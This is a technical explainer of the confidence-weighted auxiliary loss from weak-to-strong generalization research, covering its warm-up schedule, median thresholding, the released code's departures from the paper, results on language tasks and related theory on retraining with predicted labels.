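where η is the learning rate and K_ji measures how far a change made for example i carries over to example j. The private-probability picture assumes that K_ji is zero for any two different examples.

Suppose the student's prediction for one example is 0.55, the weak label is 0.1 and the mixing weight is 0.75. The target is then 0.775, which gives an upward push of 0.225. Suppose there are also three similar examples with predictions of 0.30 and weak labels of 0.1. Their targets are 0.025, so each gives a downward push of 0.275. If half of each push carries over to the first example, the combined downward push on it is about 0.41, which outweighs its own upward push. Once its prediction falls below 0.5, the hardened prediction flips and the loss reinforces the new answer.

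So the student's answer to one input can still change, mostly because of its answers to related inputs. If the student is right about most of a group of related inputs, it tends to correct its answers to the rest, but if it's wrong about most of them, the mistake spreads.

*Vision Superalignment* (2024), which applies weak-to-strong training to image models, replaces the single weight with one that adjusts to the model's confidence. This can give more weight to the labels where the student is unsure and to the student's own answers where it is sure.

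### Why the weight starts at zero

If s is the fraction of training completed, the schedule that Burns and colleagues describe is

α(s) = α_max · min(s / 0.2, 1)

With a maximum of 0.75, the weight passes one half about 13% of the way through training (s = 0.2 · (0.5 / 0.75) ≈ 0.133). With a maximum of 0.5, it reaches one half at 20% and never exceeds it.

With two passes over the data, 13% of training is roughly the first quarter of the first pass. The largest students therefore see nearly three quarters of the examples for the first time after the labels can no longer directly override their answers. Their answers on those examples depend mainly on pretraining and on what they learned from the first quarter.

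The labels have to dominate the target at first because the student hasn't yet learned the task format. It may well have learned from pretraining which sentences are grammatical, but not that 1 stands for "grammatical" in this dataset. If its own predictions made up 75% of the target from the first step, the loss would reinforce whatever class the student happened to assign to each example, and the labels would do little to correct it.

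Burns and colleagues tested base models on seven of the language tasks without finetuning. Even with a prompt written for each task, accuracy was poor for most model sizes and improved sharply only for the largest. A student being finetuned starts from a different output layer, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most students need the labels at the start of training.

The public code starts the output layer at zero instead of using the weights for the tokens "0" and "1", so every example has a probability of exactly 0.5 before the first step. The hardening rule must still assign each example a class, and the code breaks ties by choosing class 0. Without a warm-up, this would shift all the targets towards class 0 at the first step. The warm-up prevents this by starting the mixing weight at zero, so the first step uses only the labels.

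The right warm-up length has to be found by experiment. If the warm-up is too short, the loss reinforces the student's early answers before the labels have corrected them, but a longer one gives the student more time to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues used a warm-up of 20% for every student and dataset. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) varies the settings, with warm-ups over the first 20%, 50% or 100% of the training data and maximum weights of 0.5 and 0.75. With a maximum of 0.75, the weight reaches one half after 13%, 33% or 67% of training, respectively. With a maximum of 0.5 and the longest warm-up, it doesn't reach one half until the end, so a firm label can outweigh the student's own answer throughout training.

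Descriptions of the loss often omit the warm-up schedule. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, presents the weight as fixed and usually 0.5. Implementing the formula that way would result in a different training method, and the difference would be greatest in the early steps, when the student's answers are worst.

### Why the threshold moves

So far the threshold has been 0.5, but Burns and colleagues used the median of the student's probabilities in each batch.

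The batch below has eight examples, sorted by the student's probability for class 1, and the mixing weight is 0.75. That probability is above 0.5 for every example, while four of the weak labels are above 0.5 and four are below.

| Student's probability | Weak label | Target with cut-off 0.5 | Target with median cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.58 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
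| 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.775 | 0.025 |
| 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 0.76 | 0.7 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| 0.81 | 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| 0.88 | 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With the fixed cut-off, every hardened prediction is 1 and every target is at least 0.775, so even the four examples with labels below 0.5 have targets above 0.5. The student can therefore get a low loss by giving every example a high probability. The more it does so, the more strongly later batches reinforce this, until a slight initial lean has turned the student into a classifier that always gives the same answer.

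The median of this batch is 0.73, halfway between 0.70 and 0.76. Hardening at the median gives four examples a 1 and four a 0. At a weight of 0.75, the upper half of every batch then gets targets of at least 0.75 and the lower half gets targets of at most 0.25, so the targets can't all favour one class. A student that predicted 0.95 for every example would have a high loss on half of every batch.

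With a median cut-off, the hardened predictions depend only on how the student ranks the examples. Adding the same amount to every example's logit changes the probabilities but not their order, so the hardened predictions stay the same. This is useful when a student ranks examples well by how likely they are to belong to class 1 but gives probabilities that are too high or too low overall, which is plausible for a pretrained model with a new output layer.

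But in the fourth row the target is 0.20, even though the student gives class 1 a probability of 0.70 and the supervisor gives it 0.8. The hardening rule assigns the example to class 0 because three of the other examples had lower probabilities and four had higher ones. This may be the right correction if the student is leaning too far towards class 1, but if the batch simply contains more than four examples of class 1, the rule has introduced an error that neither model made.

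### What a forced half costs

Such errors are unavoidable even with a perfect student. Suppose it ranks every class-1 example above every class-0 example, and the dataset is balanced. A batch of 32, the size used on the language tasks, won't usually contain exactly 16 of each. If it contains K examples of class 1, the median puts |K − 16| examples on the wrong side. When K behaves like the number of heads in 32 coin tosses, the average is

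E|K − 16| = 16 · C(32, 16) / 2³² ≈ 2.24

where C(32, 16) is the number of ways to choose 16 examples from 32. So about 2.2 examples per batch, or 7%, get the wrong hardened prediction. Only 14% of batches split evenly, and in about one batch in five the rule gets four or more examples wrong. The share shrinks roughly with the square root of the batch size, from 14% in a batch of eight to 7% at 32 and 3.5% at 128. A running median over several recent batches would have a similar effect to a larger batch.

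The median threshold can cause severe errors on individual examples. If a well-trained student predicts about 0.95 on 18 examples of class 1 and about 0.05 on 14 of class 0, the median falls among the 18, and the two lowest of them get a hardened prediction of 0. With a weak label of 0.8, the target for each is 0.20, so the gradient is 0.75. These two correct, confident predictions get by far the largest gradients in the batch, in the wrong direction.

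The damage is limited because the errors fall on different examples in different batches. Averaged over many batches, an error rate of 7% lowers the typical class-1 target by 0.75 × 0.07, or about 0.05, which isn't nearly enough to change its class. These errors are more like random label noise, which tends to average out, than like those of a supervisor that makes the same mistake every time.

The errors also fall mostly on borderline cases. An example that outranks 60% of the dataset lands in the upper half of about 87% of batches, and one that outranks 70% does so about 99% of the time. For an example right in the middle, the hardened prediction is about equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it averages 0.5. At a mixing weight of 0.75, its average target is then 0.375 + 0.25w, where w is the weak label. This is 0.575 for a weak label of 0.8 and 0.425 for one of 0.2, so the average target falls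 on the same side of 0.5 as the weak label. The moving threshold thus restores a little of the influence that weak labels lose when the mixing weight passes one half, mainly for examples whose predictions are near the threshold.

When the classes are unequal in size, the errors from the median threshold no longer average out. If only 20% of the examples belong to class 1, a batch of 32 contains about six of them, but the median still hardens 16 predictions to 1. About ten of those 16 examples, or 30% of the batch, belong to class 0, and they will tend to be the same examples each time.

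### Does balancing matter in practice?

Burns and colleagues report that balancing with the adaptive threshold had a small or neutral effect for most pairs of models and most datasets, but brought a significant improvement in a few settings. The eight-example batch illustrates a likely reason. When the student's probabilities are spread evenly around 0.5, the median is close to 0.5, so the two cut-offs give nearly the same targets. The median matters only when the student leans towards one class, and then it can prevent a collapse.

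Their other experiments suggest a larger role for rebalancing. Besides the entropy penalty, they tried one based on the squared distance of the student's probability from 0.5. They mention negative results with confidence losses when they left out the rebalancing and when the training data were highly imbalanced. These experiments were preliminary and not fully tuned, so it's hard to say how much weight to give them.

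The median also brings outside information into training. Exactly half is the right share only because the researchers had balanced the datasets using true labels, randomly dropping examples from any class that made up more than 55% of the data. The student never sees those labels, but the threshold relies on the class balance they were used to create. In the situation the experiments are meant to represent, nobody could use true labels to check the balance. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the choice reflects a prior over the classes, and recommend computing the share from the weak model's predictions when the classes are unbalanced or more numerous. They also consider the mechanism practical only for tasks with few classes, which rules out chess, where the answer is one move among many.

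One alternative they tried needs no batch at all. Its target is proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities:

y = pw / (pw + (1 − p)(1 − w))

The product adds the student's log-odds, log(y / (1 − y)), to the supervisor's, so the target always moves from the student's current prediction toward the class the weak label favors. For a weak label of 0.2, a student at 0.6 gets a target of 0.27 and a student at 0.99 gets 0.96. The pull on the confident student is much weaker (0.03 against 0.33), but it never reverses, whereas in the confidence loss it can.

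This product loss consistently beat naive finetuning on two language tasks but did poorly compared with the main confidence loss. Replacing the product with the geometric mean gave no improvement. The geometric mean averages the two log-odds instead of adding them, so the student stops changing only when its log-odds equal the supervisor's. Naive finetuning has the same end point, which may explain the result. These were early experiments on very few tasks, but they fit the idea that weakening a wrong label helps less than letting the student's own prediction override it.

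### How the released code differs

Burns and colleagues kept the same settings in the 2024 conference version of their paper. The code in OpenAI's repository uses a different threshold, warm-up and maximum weight. According to its documentation, the code gives qualitatively similar results when the gap between the models is large and the user averages over several random seeds.

For the threshold, the code that Burns and colleagues released follows their own advice for unbalanced data. In each batch it

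1. averages the weak labels to get m, the supervisor's mean probability for class 1;
2. finds the cut-off that a fraction m of the student's class-0 probabilities fall below;
3. hardens the examples below that cut-off to class 1 and the rest to class 0.

When m is 0.5, this threshold is again the median. Its advantage is that m changes with the batch. Suppose a batch of 32 has 20 examples of class 1, and the supervisor gives those 20 an average class 1 probability of 0.7 and the other 12 an average of 0.3. Then m is 0.55, and the code hardens about 18 examples to class 1. If the ranking is perfect, two or three examples are labeled wrong, compared with four under the paper's rule. A better supervisor would reduce the error further.

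The disadvantage is that the threshold reproduces the supervisor's bias. If the supervisor gives class 1 an average probability of 0.7 on balanced data, the code will harden about 70% of each batch to class 1, even if the student ranks the examples perfectly. The paper's version avoids this error, but only because the researchers knew the true class balance.

The sudden jump in the code's mixing weight looks like a mistake. During the warm-up, the code multiplies the maximum weight by the fraction of training completed, but doesn't divide by the length of the warm-up. The table compares the resulting weights with the paper's schedule.

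| Training completed | Paper, largest students | Paper, other students | Code, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 11% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 15% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 20% and later | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The code effectively trains the student almost entirely on the labels, then adds the student's own predictions at full weight. This is closer to Reed and colleagues' two separate stages than to a gradual increase. It probably does little harm, because the student still trains mostly on the labels at first, though for less time than in the paper.

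The default weight may matter more. The code uses a maximum of 0.5 for every student, including the largest it supports, which has 72 billion parameters. The training scripts have no option to change this, so a user who wants 0.75 has to edit the code. At 0.5, when a student disagrees with a firm label, its prediction ends up close to the cut-off, where training on other examples can easily push it across because they share the same parameters. A replication that runs the code as released therefore tests a weaker version of the loss than the one behind the headline GPT-4 result.

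Rewriting the training loop to compute the confidence loss on smaller pieces of a batch changes the result, because the threshold depends on which examples the loss function receives together. Programmers often split batches this way to save memory and add up the gradients from each piece, which with plain cross-entropy gives the same result as processing the whole batch at once. The released code feeds the examples through the model in small groups but collects all 32 outputs before it computes the loss. If it computed the loss one example at a time, it would compare each probability with itself, and every hardened prediction would be class 0.

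## How much did it help on language classification tasks?

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The gain shrank as the two models came closer in size, and for smaller students the loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning. Burns and colleagues also tried about a dozen other methods on language tasks. Several gave no improvement, and none consistently matched the confidence loss.

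### How the experiment worked

The datasets cover a wide range of skills, including judging whether a film review is positive, a sentence is grammatical, a word means the same thing in two sentences, an answer to a science question is right, or someone's excuse for refusing a request is valid. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers per question, and the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. One dataset has three classes (a text supports a statement, contradicts it, or does neither), and the researchers merged the last two. Because of these changes, the scores aren't comparable with published scores on the original datasets.

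The researchers split each dataset between supervisor and student and kept examples that shared a question or a passage in the same half, so the supervisor never labelled a question it had trained on.

All the models had the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4 and differed in scale. The smallest supervisors used roughly a ten-millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. None of the models is OpenAI's released GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the paper is one with ability similar to GPT-2's.

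Students trained for up to two passes over the data, and the researchers stopped training when the student agreed best with the weak labels on held-out examples. This rule could also be used in the situation the experiment represents, where true labels are unavailable. But it favours versions of the student that imitate the supervisor, and this held back naive finetuning more than the confidence loss. When the gap between the models was large, using true labels to choose the stopping point raised PGR by about 15 points with naive finetuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss. This would have narrowed the confidence loss's lead by roughly 10 points.

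The researchers tuned their methods only on smaller models and on eight of the datasets. They did no tuning on the other 14, which are about two thirds of the total, though the paper's main text says "about half." They also did no tuning on GPT-4, the largest student, so the headline result doesn't come from tuning on that model. But the headline median includes the eight tuning datasets, so it could be slightly too high.

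### The size of the gain

Naive finetuning was already a fairly strong baseline. Even with the weakest supervisors, much larger students recovered more than 20% of the gap. PGR rose with both supervisor size and student size, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

On a hypothetical task where the supervisor scores 60% and the strong ceiling is 90%, the headline gain in PGR from 25% to 80% would raise the student's accuracy from 67.5% to 84%. Its error rate would fall from 32.5% to 16%, so the confidence loss would remove about half of its mistakes.

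The paper gives two baselines for the comparison. In the results section, naive finetuning with the smallest supervisor recovers about 25% of the gap. In the introduction, naive finetuning of GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovers about half. The confidence loss recovers nearly 80% in both passages. The baselines probably differ because the GPT-2-level model is larger than the smallest supervisor. If so, the gain is about 55 percentage points in the most extreme pairing and about 30 in a less extreme one, and people usually quote the larger figure.

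Burns and colleagues also described the resulting model differently, calling its performance close to GPT-3.5's in the paper's abstract but placing it "somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5" in the announcement.

The loss greatly improved performance on most of the datasets, and on many of them the student recovered nearly the whole gap even with the smallest supervisors.

### Where it didn't help

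The loss helped little or did some harm when the supervisor and student were close in size. The same was true on datasets with inverse scaling, where larger models do worse than smaller ones even when trained on true labels.

A short calculation shows why both exceptions are to be expected. On a two-class task, when two models disagree about an example, exactly one of them is right. Suppose they disagree on a share d of the examples, and the student's own answer is right on a share r of those. Then

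student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy = d·r − d·(1 − r) = d(2r − 1)

If the models disagree on 20% of examples and the student is right on three quarters of those, always taking the student's answer instead of the supervisor's raises accuracy by 10 points. It doesn't change accuracy if the student is right on half of them, and lowers it by 4 points if the student is right on 40%. The confidence loss shifts the outcome only part of the way towards the student's answers. It should therefore help when the student, without the supervisor's labels, would be clearly more accurate than the supervisor. A student only slightly larger than its supervisor may not be, and on a dataset with inverse scaling the larger model may be less accurate.

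The maximum mixing weight was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Some of the jump at the largest sizes may therefore come from the higher weight rather than from student size.

PGR is also a poor measure for these exceptions. If the supervisor scores 80%, the strong ceiling is 78% and the student scores 77%, then PGR is (77 − 80) / (78 − 80) = 1.5. This looks better than full recovery, even though the student scored the lowest of the three. The plotting code that Burns and colleagues released leaves out pairs in which the supervisor beats the ceiling. Accuracy is the better guide for datasets with inverse scaling.

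### The alternatives

The table lists the other training methods that Burns and colleagues tried.

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Squared or entropy penalty | Rewards predictions far from 0.5 | Helped linear probes; generally weaker than the confidence loss in finetuning |
| Product of the two models' probabilities | Uses the rescaled product as the target | Better than naive finetuning on two tasks, but well short of the confidence loss |
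| Generalised cross-entropy | Weakens the pull of labels that the student finds unlikely | No improvement |
| Random noise in the weak labels | Makes the supervisor harder to copy | Students copied it less well, especially early on, but ended up no better |
| Filtering by supervisor confidence | Keeps only the most confident weak labels | Helped only when the labels were very inaccurate |
| Stronger weight decay or dropout | Regularises the student | No significant improvement |
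| Low-rank updates (LoRA) | Restricts how finetuning can change each layer | No improvement |
| Probe first, then finetune | Trains a new output layer before the rest, to protect pretrained features | No improvement |
| Consistency under rephrasing | Penalises different answers to a reworded input | No improvement on the datasets tried |
| Weight averaging | Averages the student's parameters over the course of training | No improvement |

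The two penalties are the methods most similar to the confidence loss. They worked in linear probing, where the pretrained model stays frozen and only a new output layer is trained. The researchers used probes to screen ideas because they train quickly, and the confidence loss also showed its first positive results there. But when the whole model was trained, the penalties generally did worse than the confidence loss.

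The shape of the penalties may explain part of this. The squared penalty adds −(p − 0.5)² to the loss, where p is the student's probability for class 1. Its push on the student's logit, before any weighting, is

2(p − 0.5) · p(1 − p)

At p = 0.6 this is about 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the entropy penalty and 0.40 for a hardened target with a threshold of 0.5. A larger coefficient could make up for the difference at any one point, but the squared penalty, like the entropy penalty, drops to zero as p approaches 0.5, so it gives almost no support to a correct answer that the weak label is about to reverse. (The paper prints the entropy term as p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). Minimising that would pull predictions towards 0.5, so the sign is presumably a slip.)

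Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu proposed in 2018, takes a different approach. For a hard label to which the student gives probability p_y, the loss is

(1 − p_y^q) / q

As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is 1 − p_y. The gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by p_y^q. With q = 0.7, a label to which the student assigns 90% probability keeps 93% of its cross-entropy gradient, and one to which it assigns 10% keeps only 20%. Labels that the student rates as unlikely therefore have less influence, as in the confidence loss. However, the gradient never changes direction, so with enough training the student still moves to the label. The product loss has the same limitation.

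The ranking is only weak evidence, because these were early experiments without full tuning. Burns and colleagues say that some of the methods might work with more care, and that regularisation could matter more where students can fit the weak labels well, which their own students did rather badly. Other researchers have since returned to losses designed for noisy labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* tests the confidence loss alongside two losses that combine ordinary cross-entropy with a reversed version, which swaps the label and the prediction. One of the two adjusts the balance between these terms to the supervisor's confidence, measured as the weak label's distance from 0.5.

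### Would a prompt have done as well?

Prompting may elicit a large pretrained model's knowledge without finetuning. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven of the tasks, using prompts that began with an instruction, such as to answer 1 if the proposed answer is correct and 0 otherwise, followed by five labelled examples. With true labels in the prompt, the largest models performed nearly as well as with full finetuning on many tasks.

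Burns and colleagues then replaced the true labels in the prompt with the supervisor's. Accuracy fell, though less with better supervisors, so a student can also pick up a supervisor's mistakes from a prompt. Prompting with weak labels was much worse than naive finetuning for smaller students, but matched or beat it for the largest. Finetuning with the confidence loss still generally outperformed prompting, and the conference version describes the difference as significant at small and intermediate sizes.

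The headline result is less impressive because naively finetuning GPT-4 on a whole training set of weak labels was sometimes no better than prompting it with five of them. Prompting could therefore have provided some of the confidence loss's gain over naive finetuning much more simply, and it is the fairer baseline for the largest student. The confidence loss generally beats prompting too, but by less. It is hard to say how much less, because the prompting results are averages over seven tasks and the headline result is a median over 22.

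The researchers think it highly likely that the pretraining data contained questions much like those in the science dataset, and many of the other tasks may have appeared there in some form. This pretraining leakage, as they call it, would help explain why prompting works so well, but they warn that it could also make their finetuning results too optimistic. If the student has already seen similar tasks, its confident answers will be unusually reliable, and a loss that reinforces those answers will work unusually well. The researchers conjecture, but hadn't tested, that leakage helps prompting even more than finetuning, in which case the comparison understates the confidence loss's advantage. The image experiment with AlexNet and DINO avoids leakage, but its students were trained without the confidence loss, so it isn't evidence about the gain from that loss.

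### What a median over 22 tasks leaves out

The median is a sensible summary here because PGR can take extreme values when the gap is narrow, but a rise in the median can hide large drops on individual tasks. For example, three tasks might have PGRs of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.85 under naive finetuning, and 0.80, 0.85 and 0.10 with the confidence loss. The median rises from 0.25 to 0.80, although the third task's PGR falls by 0.75. In the 2023 results, the loss helped on most datasets, but "nearly 80%" is a median, and the PGR on a particular task could be far higher or lower.

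The researchers plotted accuracy for each dataset separately, but for confidentiality they replaced the names with numbers in a random order. Readers can see that the loss failed on some datasets, but not which ones. So they can't check, for example, whether the gains were larger for factual questions than for ethical judgements, or for tasks that probably appeared in pretraining.

The plots also show that the range of accuracies differs between tasks. In the conference version, the accuracy axis covers 80% to 90% for one dataset, 84% to 98% for another, and 50% to 90% for several others. If the axis covers only 10 points, the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling is at most 10 points, so each point of accuracy is worth at least 10 points of PGR. With a 30-point gap, each point of accuracy is worth about three points of PGR, but the median counts both kinds of task equally.

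Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the original experiment, because the models are closed. Researchers using open models have had to work with much smaller gaps between student and supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the original confidence loss as a baseline, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervising an 8-billion-parameter one. EleutherAI used a half-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student, and found possible signs of a consistent benefit. The largest gain in 2023 came at a compute ratio of roughly ten million to one, so a smaller gain in these tests wouldn't contradict the 2023 result.

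GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the 2023 prompting results improved sharply with scale, so a current model would probably solve most of these 22 tasks from a short prompt. Repeating the experiment with today's strongest models as students would require harder tasks, preferably ones that can't have appeared in their pretraining data.

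## Which supervisor errors does it correct?

The confidence loss mainly helps the student copy fewer of the mistakes it would otherwise learn gradually. It helps much less with mistakes that are very easy to learn, because the student may already have adopted them before its own predictions gain much weight.

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues measured how often the student agreed with the supervisor, separately for test examples the supervisor got right and those it got wrong. The confidence loss reduced agreement significantly, mostly on the examples the supervisor got wrong.

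### What agreement shows

On a two-class task, a student is right when it agrees with a correct supervisor or disagrees with a mistaken one. Let e be the supervisor's error rate, g the share of its correct answers that the student agrees with, and b the share of its mistakes that the student repeats. Then

agreement = (1 − e)g + eb

student's accuracy = (1 − e)g + e(1 − b)

Two hypothetical students of a supervisor with a 30% error rate show the effect:

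| g | b | Agreement | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 87.5% | 75.5% |
| 0.94 | 0.40 | 77.8% | 83.8% |

Subtracting the first formula from the second gives e(1 − 2b), so a student's accuracy is higher than its agreement with the supervisor exactly when it repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that accuracy was higher than agreement in a handful of the settings where the confidence loss worked best.

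Larger students also copied fewer mistakes under naive finetuning, even though they have more capacity to fit the labels. The trend was strongest on examples the supervisor got wrong, and also appeared when the researchers measured cross-entropy instead of accuracy. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data. The auxiliary loss therefore worked against a tendency to copy mistakes that was already weaker in the largest students.

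### Does the loss stop late copying?

Under naive finetuning with a large gap between the models, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell. Across all pairs of models, stopping at the best true-label accuracy gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end. It was also about 10 points higher than stopping on weak labels, so weak-label stopping achieved only about a third of that gain. For large gaps, the confidence loss reduced the advantage of true-label stopping over weak-label stopping from about 15 points to about 5.

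One would expect this if the loss limits how much the student copies the supervisor's errors late in training. A student that learns the task first and the errors afterwards is most accurate partway through training. If it doesn't go on to learn the errors, its accuracy stays near the peak and the stopping point matters less. The drop in agreement on mistakes also fits this explanation.

The agreement figures show where the accuracy gain came from, but neither measurement isolates its cause. Any method that raises accuracy a lot must reduce agreement on the supervisor's mistakes. For example, if the supervisor scores 60% and the student 84%, the student must have corrected at least 24 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes per hundred examples.

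The stopping results have a similar problem, because a student near its ceiling has less to gain from better stopping. The headline PGRs of 25% with naive finetuning and 80% with the confidence loss leave 75 and 20 points to gain. If those figures are typical of large gaps, better stopping recovered about a fifth of the available points with naive finetuning (15 of 75) and a quarter with the confidence loss (5 of 20). By that measure, the loss didn't reduce overfitting.

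It's also possible that the student copied less simply because the labels made up a smaller part of its target. The product loss, which only reduces the influence of wrong labels, did worse in preliminary tests, so the student's hardened prediction probably matters too.

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) also describes the loss as protection against overfitting to weak labels, and reports a slight improvement with a mixing weight of 0.2. At that weight, a confident but wrong weak label can still override the student's answer.

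### Equal accuracy, different errors

Artificial errors show more directly which mistakes matter, because they allow label accuracy to stay fixed. Burns and colleagues began with linear probes on science questions. After finding that students could remove random errors but not the errors of a supervisor they could simulate perfectly, they combined the two by adding random flips to the labels of a probe that used only 300 of the student's features. The student's accuracy came close to the probe's accuracy before the flips, so ordinary training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

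They then finetuned students on several sets of artificial labels. Each set started from the true labels and had enough flips to match a weak model's error rate, so only the choice of flipped examples differed:

- random examples
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the examples on which the ceiling model was most confidently correct

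PGR varied greatly between these sets, although their labels were equally accurate. When the errors came from a real supervisor, students often generalised well at first and then began to learn the errors, and the confidence loss reduced this overfitting. Students overfit much faster when the labels were flipped on the longest prompts, which left less time for the loss to help. When the flips were random, generalisation often kept improving throughout training, so the loss had less to correct. The loss therefore helped most clearly with errors that students learned at an intermediate speed.

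A simple calculation shows how equally accurate labels can teach the student different things. Suppose the student's pretrained features provide a score s, distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, and the true class is +1 when s is positive and −1 when it is negative. Examples with scores far from zero are clear cases. The average of s times the label measures how strongly the labels teach the student to use the score in the right direction.

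| Labels flipped | Average of s × label |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| The 30% with scores closest to zero | 0.41 |
| A random 30% | 0.20 |
| The 30% with scores furthest from zero | −0.01 |

During the warm-up, the confidence loss relies on the labels to connect the student's knowledge with the answers 0 and 1. Flipping the labels of the clearest examples destroys this signal, while flipping those of unclear examples barely weakens it. The loss might be expected to do best on the clearest examples, so errors there are a serious problem: the student may never learn which answer its knowledge corresponds to.

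When the supervisor's errors depend on prompt length, the student can fit every label, including the wrong ones, by learning the real task and a rule that reverses the answer for long prompts.

### Putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, in a form such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then copy the supervisor by reading one word.

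Both training methods did poorly:

| | Original tasks | Supervisor's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The figures for the modified prompts are mean PGRs across tasks. The uncertainty on the confidence loss result is more than twice the mean, so the average gain could easily be zero. Several tasks did show meaningful generalisation, so the loss can sometimes help when copying is easy, but nearly all of its usual advantage disappeared.

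The formula for the loss suggests why. The student can learn to copy the answer in the prompt almost immediately, while the weak labels still make up most of the target. By the time the student's own predictions carry much weight in the target, they already match the supervisor's. If the supervisor gives the wrong class a probability of 0.7, the student's hardened prediction is also wrong. At a mixing weight of 0.75, the target probability for that class is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 = 0.925, so the loss makes the student more confident in the mistake than the supervisor was.

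This is a problem for the analogy with human supervision. The 2023 students were rather bad at imitating their supervisors, but a superhuman model may have a very good internal model of what people would say. If so, human errors might be more like the supervisor errors in the answer-in-the-prompt test than those in the original tasks.

### When self-made labels remove random errors

Theorists have studied when a model's own predictions are better labels than the ones it was trained on. The easiest case is when labels are flipped at random. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) analysed this case in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, using a linear classifier for two separated groups of points, where each label is independently wrong with probability p. They train the classifier on the noisy labels, replace every label with its hard prediction, and train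 again.

Retraining helps because a wrongly labelled point far from the decision boundary is surrounded by correctly labelled ones, so the classifier follows the majority and corrects the label. In one simulation, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the classes were far apart, but did not improve it when they were close together.

Their proof of an improvement applies when p is close to one half and the number of examples n is in a certain range. If m is the number of input features, then, ignoring constant factors, n must lie between

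(m / (1 − 2p)²) · log(m / (1 − 2p)²) and m² / (1 − 2p)²

Das and colleagues also tried retraining only on examples where the prediction matched the given label. This raised accuracy by 11.7% for a small language model trained to classify news with deliberately randomised labels. The confidence loss, by contrast, also keeps the examples where the two disagree.

Hard labels seem to be enough for this kind of correction. In *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) studied a linear classifier that repeatedly trains on its own predictions. When all the original labels were correct, soft predictions lowered the error rate by less than 0.4%. With noisy labels, the gains were larger, and hard predictions often did about as well as soft ones. They conclude that the main benefit comes from removing label noise, not from extra information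 in the probabilities, though their derivation uses a method from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous. Too many rounds made the classifier worse, and unequal classes made it hard to learn from the classifier's predictions alone.

### The best way to combine label and prediction

Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, derived the best possible target for a similar problem with two Gaussian clusters and random flips. In terms of log-odds, it is a sum:

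target = evidence from the given label + evidence from the model's score + prior log-odds of the classes

A label that is wrong with probability p contributes log((1 − p)/p) in favour of its class. If the classes are equally likely, the resulting rule has the same form as the product loss that Burns and colleagues tried. The table compares this rule with the confidence loss for a weak label of 0.7, a mixing weight of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.5.

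| Student's probability | Target from the product rule | Target from the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.175 |
| 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.175 |
| 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.925 |

The product rule and the confidence loss nearly agree when the student is confident. When the student is unsure, the product rule favours the supervisor, while the confidence loss turns the student's slight preference into a firm answer. According to this theory, the confidence loss combines the evidence poorly, but it did better in the experiments.

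The likely reason is that the theory's assumptions don't hold. Adding the evidence is correct only if the label's errors are independent of the model's. The algorithm that Javanmard and colleagues analyse includes a correction for the effect of each example's own target on the model's prediction. A student trained on weak labels has partly learned to reproduce them, so the product rule counts some of the supervisor's evidence twice. The confidence loss gives less weight to the supervisor, which may partly compensate for this double counting.

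They also found that repeated retraining, even with the best rule, improves a poor initial model but can make a good one worse. In an experiment with 45% of labels flipped at random, as in the theory, ten rounds of a practical version of the rule raised accuracy at telling photographs of pho from ramen from 58.1% to 76.6%. Retraining on predictions alone reached 62.6%.

### Systematic errors need correctly labelled neighbours

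Results about random label flips don't directly apply to a weak supervisor, whose mistakes are systematic. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) treats the supervisor's errors as a fixed function of the input. In this theory, correction depends on whether mislabelled examples resemble correctly labelled ones.

Suppose a simple rule labels film reviews as positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". The rule gets "The plot is incredible nonsense" wrong and "The plot is horrible nonsense" right. A student that counts words can fit both labels, so it learns the rule. A student that represents the two sentences as nearly the same will tend to give them the same answer, which contradicts one of the labels. If most similar reviews have correct labels, the student fits more labels overall by calling both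 sentences negative, which contradicts the incorrect label.

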